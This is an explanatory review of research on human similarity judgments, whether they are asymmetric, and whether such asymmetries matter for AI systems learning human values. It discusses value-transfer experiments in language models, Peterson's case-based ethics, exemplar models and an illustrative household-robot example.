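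Training improved the networks' agreement with people most on comparisons between broad categories. The networks matched the majority choice on 36% to 57% of these questions before training and 66% to 69% afterwards. Individual participants matched the majority of the others on 62%. Training also made the networks better at recognising a category from a single example in 32 of 40 tests, and raised their accuracy on photographs that most networks misclassify by up to 9.5 percentage points.

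Some of these gains could come from copying a large, capable teacher, regardless of which similarities it encodes. The before-and-after figures don't separate this effect from that of the human choices.

Neither study allowed the similarity of A to B to differ from the similarity of B to A. Sucholutsky and Griffiths define alignment by ordinary distances between embeddings. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a 2024 preprint by Muttenthaler and colleagues, gives the teacher's similarity as (Wxᵢ + b)·(Wxⱼ + b), which applies the same transform to both images. Neither study measured values, so their relevance to value learning depends on the assumption that learning what people approve of is like learning to recognise a new kind of object.

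### Transfer between values in language models

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies a relation that does have a direction, namely how training a language model on one value affects its other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. They trained separate copies of four models on individual values and tested each copy on the other values, using scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

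Their measure of transfer from value A to value B is the share of the possible improvement on B that training on A achieves. If training on A raises a model's score on B from 0.6 to 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, the transfer is 0.5, because the score rose by 0.2 out of a possible 0.4. The transfer from B to A can be different, so the table of transfers is directional.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these transfers from cosines between representations of the values. Embeddings of the values' written descriptions gave a correlation of only 0.05. The best methods, which used the model's internal activity as it applied each value, reached 0.45. Cosine is symmetric, so the researchers also estimated the highest correlation that any symmetric measure could achieve. They averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair of values and correlated the averages with the original table, which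 gave 0.89.

That figure overstates how symmetric transfer is. Each average includes the number it is used to predict, so the correlation would be about 0.71 even if the two directions were unrelated. If r is the correlation between the two directions, the expected figure is √((1 + r)/2), so 0.89 implies that r is about 0.58. Roughly a fifth of the variation in transfer would then depend on direction.

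Some of that fifth must be measurement noise, and some could be item bias, if training on certain values affects all the others more strongly. The three-item test for ratings could help separate item bias from asymmetries specific to particular pairs. The transfers show how training changes a model, not how people judge similarity, so they don't show that a model needs people's asymmetries to learn people's values. Better symmetric measures could currently improve predictions of transfer more than directional ones could, since the best result so far is 0.45 and the estimated limit for a symmetric measure is 0.89.

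## Does asymmetry matter for learning human values?

A system that learns values by comparing new cases with familiar ones might go wrong if it compares them symmetrically and people do not. The full argument has four steps:

1. People state their values in terms of concepts, such as theft or fairness.
2. They extend these concepts to new cases by judging how similar the cases are to familiar ones.
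3. Their similarity judgments depend on the direction of comparison.
4. A system that compares cases symmetrically will therefore extend people's values wrongly.

Different researchers defend different steps. Those who have done the most to connect values with similarity use symmetric similarities, so they accept the second step but not the third.

### Values and concepts

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system has to share people's concepts before it can share their values. It gives the example of a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one. The child and an adult may disagree about how to share the juice fairly because the child doesn't yet have the adult's concept of volume.

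In their earlier paper, which includes the bike-lane example, Rane and colleagues tested a similar idea with simulated people in mazes. They describe Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant but doesn't realise she can reach the bakery by cutting through unlocked buildings. In the maze version, the simulated person reached the preferred goal in one of three mazes. A learning program that assumed the person knew about the shortcuts wrongly concluded that the person preferred the other goal. A program that also inferred what the person knew got the preference right, as did 70% of 100 human participants.

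This shows how a learner can mistake ignorance for a preference. But the mistake is about which facts Alice takes into account, not how similar two things seem to her, and it would occur even if all human similarity judgments were symmetric.

### Concepts as regions in a space

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors connects concepts with similarity in his theory of conceptual spaces. *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges* (2016) describes these spaces as having dimensions such as weight, hue and brightness, with similar objects close together. A property is a convex region, so anything between two of its members also belongs to it, and the centre of the region can serve as the property's prototype. The theory assumes that distance in the space is a metric, and therefore symmetric.

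Gärdenfors's main books on the theory don't discuss ethics, but the philosopher Martin Peterson applied it to moral questions in a 2017 book, *The Ethics of Technology*. Peterson later proposed the same approach for autonomous systems, partly because it doesn't require anyone to assign a numerical value to every outcome in advance. It starts from Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike and uses five principles: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Lokhorst (2018), in the review *Martin Peterson*, quotes the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

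1. Choose paradigm cases, in which there is little doubt about what to do and why.
2. Find the principle that best explains the verdict in each paradigm case.
3. Judge how similar all the cases are to one another, including the new ones.
4. Apply to each new case the principle of the paradigm case it most resembles.

For example, China's internet censorship is a paradigm case for the autonomy principle. A new case falls under that principle if it is closer to China's internet censorship than to any other paradigm case.

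Verheyen and Peterson tested whether people share such a space. They analysed answers from 392 engineering students, who rated the moral similarity of every pair from a set of ten cases. The average ratings were very consistent between groups of students. In three-dimensional maps of the ratings, the two cases chosen to represent each principle lay close together. But individual students disagreed a lot. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.29 in one version of the survey and 0.23 in the other.

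The students answered the question "How similar are the following cases from a moral point of view?" once per pair, so the study couldn't show whether moral similarity is asymmetric.

Shrader-Frechette (2017), in a review of Peterson's *The Ethics of Technology*, objects that "moral similarity" is too vague to measure. One participant might compare two technologies by their potential for catastrophe and another by their fairness, so averaging their ratings would make little sense. Shrader-Frechette also argues that Peterson's short case descriptions steer participants towards particular principles. The description of greenhouse-gas emissions mentioned only sustainability, and most participants unsurprisingly chose the sustainability principle. Lokhorst asks why there should be five principles, since four or six would divide the space just as well.

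The method also leaves many of the difficult moral judgments to the person using it. Peterson ideally wanted to decide each case by a single principle, without weighing it against others. Shea (2019), in another review of *The Ethics of Technology*, found that weighing was still needed in other forms, such as when people disagreed about which paradigm case was most similar.

These objections are more basic than the one about symmetry. If two people have different aspects of a case in mind, a directional distance won't make their judgments comparable. Verheyen and Peterson's average ratings are reliable, which shows that the ratings aren't arbitrary, but individual students' ratings correlate weakly with each other, as we would expect if Shrader-Frechette's objection is right.

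The closest precedent for the whole argument comes from law, where judges compare new cases with earlier ones. In *Understanding Similarity*, Hahn and Chater (1998) considered whether AI systems that reason from legal cases should allow for asymmetric similarity. They wrote that the asymmetries found in experiments had been fairly small, but argued that nobody could judge whether symmetry was a close enough approximation for legal materials until someone measured the asymmetry there. Neither Verheyen and Peterson nor Wynn and colleagues, who built the game about stealing and other everyday acts, collected moral comparisons in both orders, so their data don't settle this question for values either.

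### An example in which direction changes the verdict

Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to take a neighbour's ladder without asking and return it the same evening. It has learned that people condemn stealing a bicycle and accept borrowing a pen from a colleague's desk. Stealing a bicycle is the most prominent of the three acts, so people judge taking the ladder to be more similar to stealing a bicycle than stealing a bicycle is to taking the ladder. The table gives made-up similarities on an arbitrary scale.

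| Comparison | Ladder and bicycle | Ladder and pen | Share of the vote for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder as subject | 1.6 | 1.3 | 57% |
| Ladder as referent | 0.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Average of the two orders | 1.0 | 1.4 | 40% |

The last column gives each known case's label more weight the more similar that case is to the new one. This rule comes from exemplar models in psychology, which assume that people classify a new item by comparing it with examples stored in memory. In Nosofsky's *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, the probability of putting an item in a category depends on its summed similarity to the category's stored members. Here, a case with similarity s has weight exp(s). With the ladder as the subject, the bicycle has weight exp(1.6) = 4.95 and the pen has weight exp(1.3) = 3.67, so the bicycle's label, "wrong", gets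 4.95 / 8.62, or 57%, of the total.

A robot that followed the majority would leave the ladder alone if it used the directional similarities in the first row, but would take it if it used the symmetric averages. Peterson's rule of following the most similar paradigm case would produce the same reversal.

The example needs a large asymmetry to work. Reversing the order changes the bicycle's similarity by 1.2, while the bicycle's and pen's averages differ by only 0.4. For countries, Tversky and Gati found an average asymmetry of only 0.42 points on a 20-point scale. If one known case's similarity to the new case rose by half that amount and the other's fell by half, a different case would become the more similar one only if their average similarities were within 0.42 points of each other. With the largest average asymmetry compatible with the big replication, they would have to be within about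 0.07 points. Some pairs may have larger asymmetries, but most verdicts wouldn't be close enough to change.

The table also shows that choosing the wrong direction could be worse than ignoring direction. If people treat the known case as the referent, the correct figure is 57%. A robot that reversed the comparison would get 25%, which is further off than the symmetric 40%.

### Replacing directional similarity with case weights

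A symmetric learner can still reach the directional verdict if it gives some known cases more weight than others. Let q be the new case and e a known case. If the asymmetry comes only from item biases, the directional similarity is

s(q,e) = m(q,e) + r(q) + c(e),

where m is symmetric, r(q) is the bias of the new case as subject and c(e) is the bias of the known case as referent. In the example, m is the average of the two orders, r is −0.1 for the ladder, and c is 0.7 for the bicycle and 0 for the pen. This gives 1.0 − 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.6 for the bicycle and 1.4 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.3 for the pen, as in the first row of the table.

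The share of the vote for a label L is the number of votes from known cases with that label, divided by the votes from all known cases:

P(L|q) = Σ_{e in L} exp[s(q,e)] / Σ_{all e} exp[s(q,e)].

Each term is a product of three parts, exp[r(q)] × exp[c(e)] × exp[m(q,e)]. The first part is the same for every known case, so it cancels. If we write w(e) for exp[c(e)], what remains is

P(L|q) = Σ_{e in L} w(e) exp[m(q,e)] / Σ_{all e} w(e) exp[m(q,e)].

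This is a vote based on symmetric similarity, in which each known case has a fixed weight. The bicycle's weight is exp(0.7) = 2.01 and the pen's is 1. The bicycle's symmetric similarity of 1.0 gives it 2.01 × 2.72 = 5.47 votes, and the pen gets 4.06. "Wrong" again gets 57% of the vote.

Psychologists already use such weights. *stsimGCM*, software for Nosofsky's generalized context model, can give each stored example its own memory strength (Schlegelmilch and Wills, 2023). Only the relative strengths matter, so multiplying all of them by 5 changes nothing.

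A learner could estimate the weights from people's verdicts on new cases, without asking anyone for a directional similarity rating. It would need more than one known case per category, though. As Schlegelmilch and Wills point out, weights that differ only between categories have the same effect as a general bias towards one category. With one bicycle theft and one borrowed pen, the robot couldn't tell whether people give the theft extra weight or just tend to call things wrong.

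Case weights also fit into Peterson's geometry. Suppose two paradigm cases lie at 0 and 10 on a line, so the boundary between their principles is at 5. If the first case is more prominent and we subtract 2 from every distance to it, the boundary moves to 6, where 6 − 2 = 10 − 6. In two or more dimensions, the boundary curves around the second case, so the first case's region is no longer convex, although Gärdenfors's theory requires it to be. Subtracting a constant from the squared distances to the first case instead keeps the boundary straight and both regions convex. Johannesson, whom Gärdenfors supervised, had already added prominence to a geometric model of similarity.

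### Asymmetries that case weights miss

The bias of the new case, r(q), cancels only because the vote compares known cases with one another. It would matter to a robot that asked its owner for advice whenever the known cases were not similar enough to the new one. In the ladder example, the known cases have 8.62 votes in total, but they would have 9.53 without the ladder's bias of −0.1. A robot that asked for advice below 9 votes would ask only because of the bias. Case weights alone can't reproduce this effect, because the robot would also need to estimate the bias of each new case.

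Case weights also can't reproduce asymmetries that are specific to particular pairs. With one bicycle theft and one borrowed pen as the known cases, the weights shift the log odds of "wrong" by the same amount for every new case. For the ladder, the symmetric similarities give log odds of 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4, and the directional ones give 1.6 − 1.3 = 0.3, so the weights must add 0.7. Suppose picking apples from a neighbour's overhanging branch has a symmetric similarity of 1.2 to both known cases. The weights that fit the ladder then give log odds of 0.7, or a 67% share for "wrong". If people's verdicts on the apples were evenly split, no single set of weights could fit both the ladder and the apples.

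Researchers could look for pair-specific asymmetries by checking whether the shift stays constant across many new cases. Errors in the symmetric similarities could also make it vary, so researchers would need directional ratings of the same cases to rule them out.

Legal reasoning has a directional problem that neither kind of weight solves. Hahn and Chater describe an heir who murdered the person he was due to inherit from. The rules of inheritance literally applied, but the court refused to let him benefit from his crime. A system can often ignore a feature that the earlier case has and the new one lacks, but an extra feature in the new case, like the murder, can overturn the usual verdict.

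Tversky's contrast model can give extra weight to the subject's features. But if the saliences of features simply add up, a feature that only the new case has lowers its similarity to every known case by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the vote. Most extra features, such as the heir's hair colour, shouldn't make a difference anyway. To reach the right verdict, a system needs the principle that people shouldn't profit from their crimes, which a similarity score can't supply.

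### Systems that score cases directly

Many AI systems judge a case without comparing it with stored cases. For example, a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, computes a score from its internal representation of the text. The symmetry of cosine similarity between two representations doesn't limit which scores the model can give them.

Even a simple scoring function can generalize more in one direction than in another. Suppose that stealing candy has the embedding (1, 2) and robbery has (4, 3). Their dot product is 10 in either order. The system scores an act by multiplying each entry of its embedding by a learned weight and adding the results. The weights start at zero, and training makes the smallest change that gives the trained act a score of −1.

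- **Training on stealing candy** produces the weights (−0.2, −0.4). Robbery then scores 4 × (−0.2) + 3 × (−0.4) = −2.
- **Training on robbery** produces the weights (−0.16, −0.12). Stealing candy then scores 1 × (−0.16) + 2 × (−0.12) = −0.4.

Although the dot product is symmetric, the lesson about candy affects robbery five times as much as the lesson about robbery affects candy, because the embedding for robbery is longer and training on a longer vector needs a smaller change in the weights. Symmetric similarity therefore doesn't imply symmetric generalization, so the fourth step of the argument doesn't follow from the other three.

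These asymmetries may not match people's. For example, the length of an embedding may reflect how common a word is rather than anything about morality. A scoring function can correct such mismatches if it is trained on enough examples. With few examples, it depends more on how the embeddings are arranged. This is consistent with the experiments in which human-like similarities helped systems handle new actions and categories.

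Rane and colleagues add in *Concept Alignment* that human-like representations don't guarantee that a model uses concepts as people do. By the same reasoning, a difference in cosine similarity doesn't prove that a system will misjudge people's values. Testing the system's judgments on new cases is more informative.

### Wording and typical cases

If asymmetries come from the wording of a comparison, a system that learns from people's answers has to account for the wording, but it doesn't need an asymmetric concept of theft. Researchers could also avoid the problem by asking people to judge each act separately instead of comparing acts.

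Inferences from typical to atypical cases are harder to explain as an effect of wording, and extending a value to a new case is also an inference. People who condemn an ordinary theft probably condemn most other thefts, but if they condemn an unusual one, such as stealing a shipwreck, the reason may be specific to that case. A good learner should therefore generalize more from ordinary thefts, however people word their comparisons.

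But this asymmetry doesn't require directional similarity either. In Rips's model of such inferences, it comes from the typicality of the known case, which is a property of that case alone. A learner can represent typicality as a weight on each known case, so that ordinary thefts count more in the vote than unusual ones. If people also prefer conclusions about typical cases, as Hampton and Cannon found for animals, that preference depends only on the new case, so it would affect every vote equally and leave the result unchanged.

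### Whether a system should copy human asymmetries

A system may need to predict an asymmetry without acting on it. If the robot's owner is more likely to object when someone compares taking the ladder to stealing than when someone compares stealing to taking the ladder, the robot can use this to anticipate an argument. Whether the robot should treat the comparison as a reason to leave the ladder alone depends on whether the owner would still accept the comparison after thinking it over.

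People's similarity judgments can lead them to choices that are hard to defend. *Similarity and the trustworthiness of distributive judgements* (2018) reports an experiment on choices about whom to save from harm. Two-fifths of participants used a shortcut based on similarity. When the options seemed to prevent harms of similar size but save different numbers of people, the shortcut favoured saving more people. The shortcut led to choices inconsistent with every standard theory of justice. It did not depend on the order of comparison, but a system that imitated these participants perfectly would make the same inconsistent choices.

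Verheyen and Peterson also separate the moral opinions people hold from those they ought to hold. They suggest using their map to analyse new cases only if one further assumes that people's similarity judgments are, on average, reasonably accurate. If swapping the two cases in a question changes the judgment, that is a reason to doubt the assumption for that pair.

A difference between the two directions isn't always a mistake, though. Someone may let their view of bicycle theft guide their view of the ladder, but not the reverse, because they are much more certain about the theft. This is consistent with treating like cases alike, since a clear case is better evidence than a doubtful one. Giving the theft extra weight because the news often reports bicycle thefts is harder to justify. In the colour experiment, showing some colours more often was enough to make similarity ratings more asymmetric,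 and repeated exposure might do the same for moral cases.

A fitted weight of 2.01 could come from certainty, typicality or mere familiarity, which is a practical reason to keep case weights separate from the similarity scores. People could see that the theft counts about twice as much as the pen, and that weighting them equally lowers the share for "wrong" from 57% to 40%, so the robot takes the ladder. They could then decide which verdict they accept. An asymmetry spread across thousands of matrix entries would be much harder to find and remove.

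In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) go further and argue that alignment depends on a system's capacity for moral reasoning and how it uses that capacity, rather than on direct imitation of human judgments. In their framework, anyone with limited resources has to trade off how many beings to consider against how thoroughly to work out the effects on them. They treat moral theories as strategies that suit different versions of this problem. Judging by similarity to a familiar case could be a sensible shortcut for a person with little time but unnecessary for a system that can work through the consequences. Such a system would still have to learn from people which consequences matter to them.
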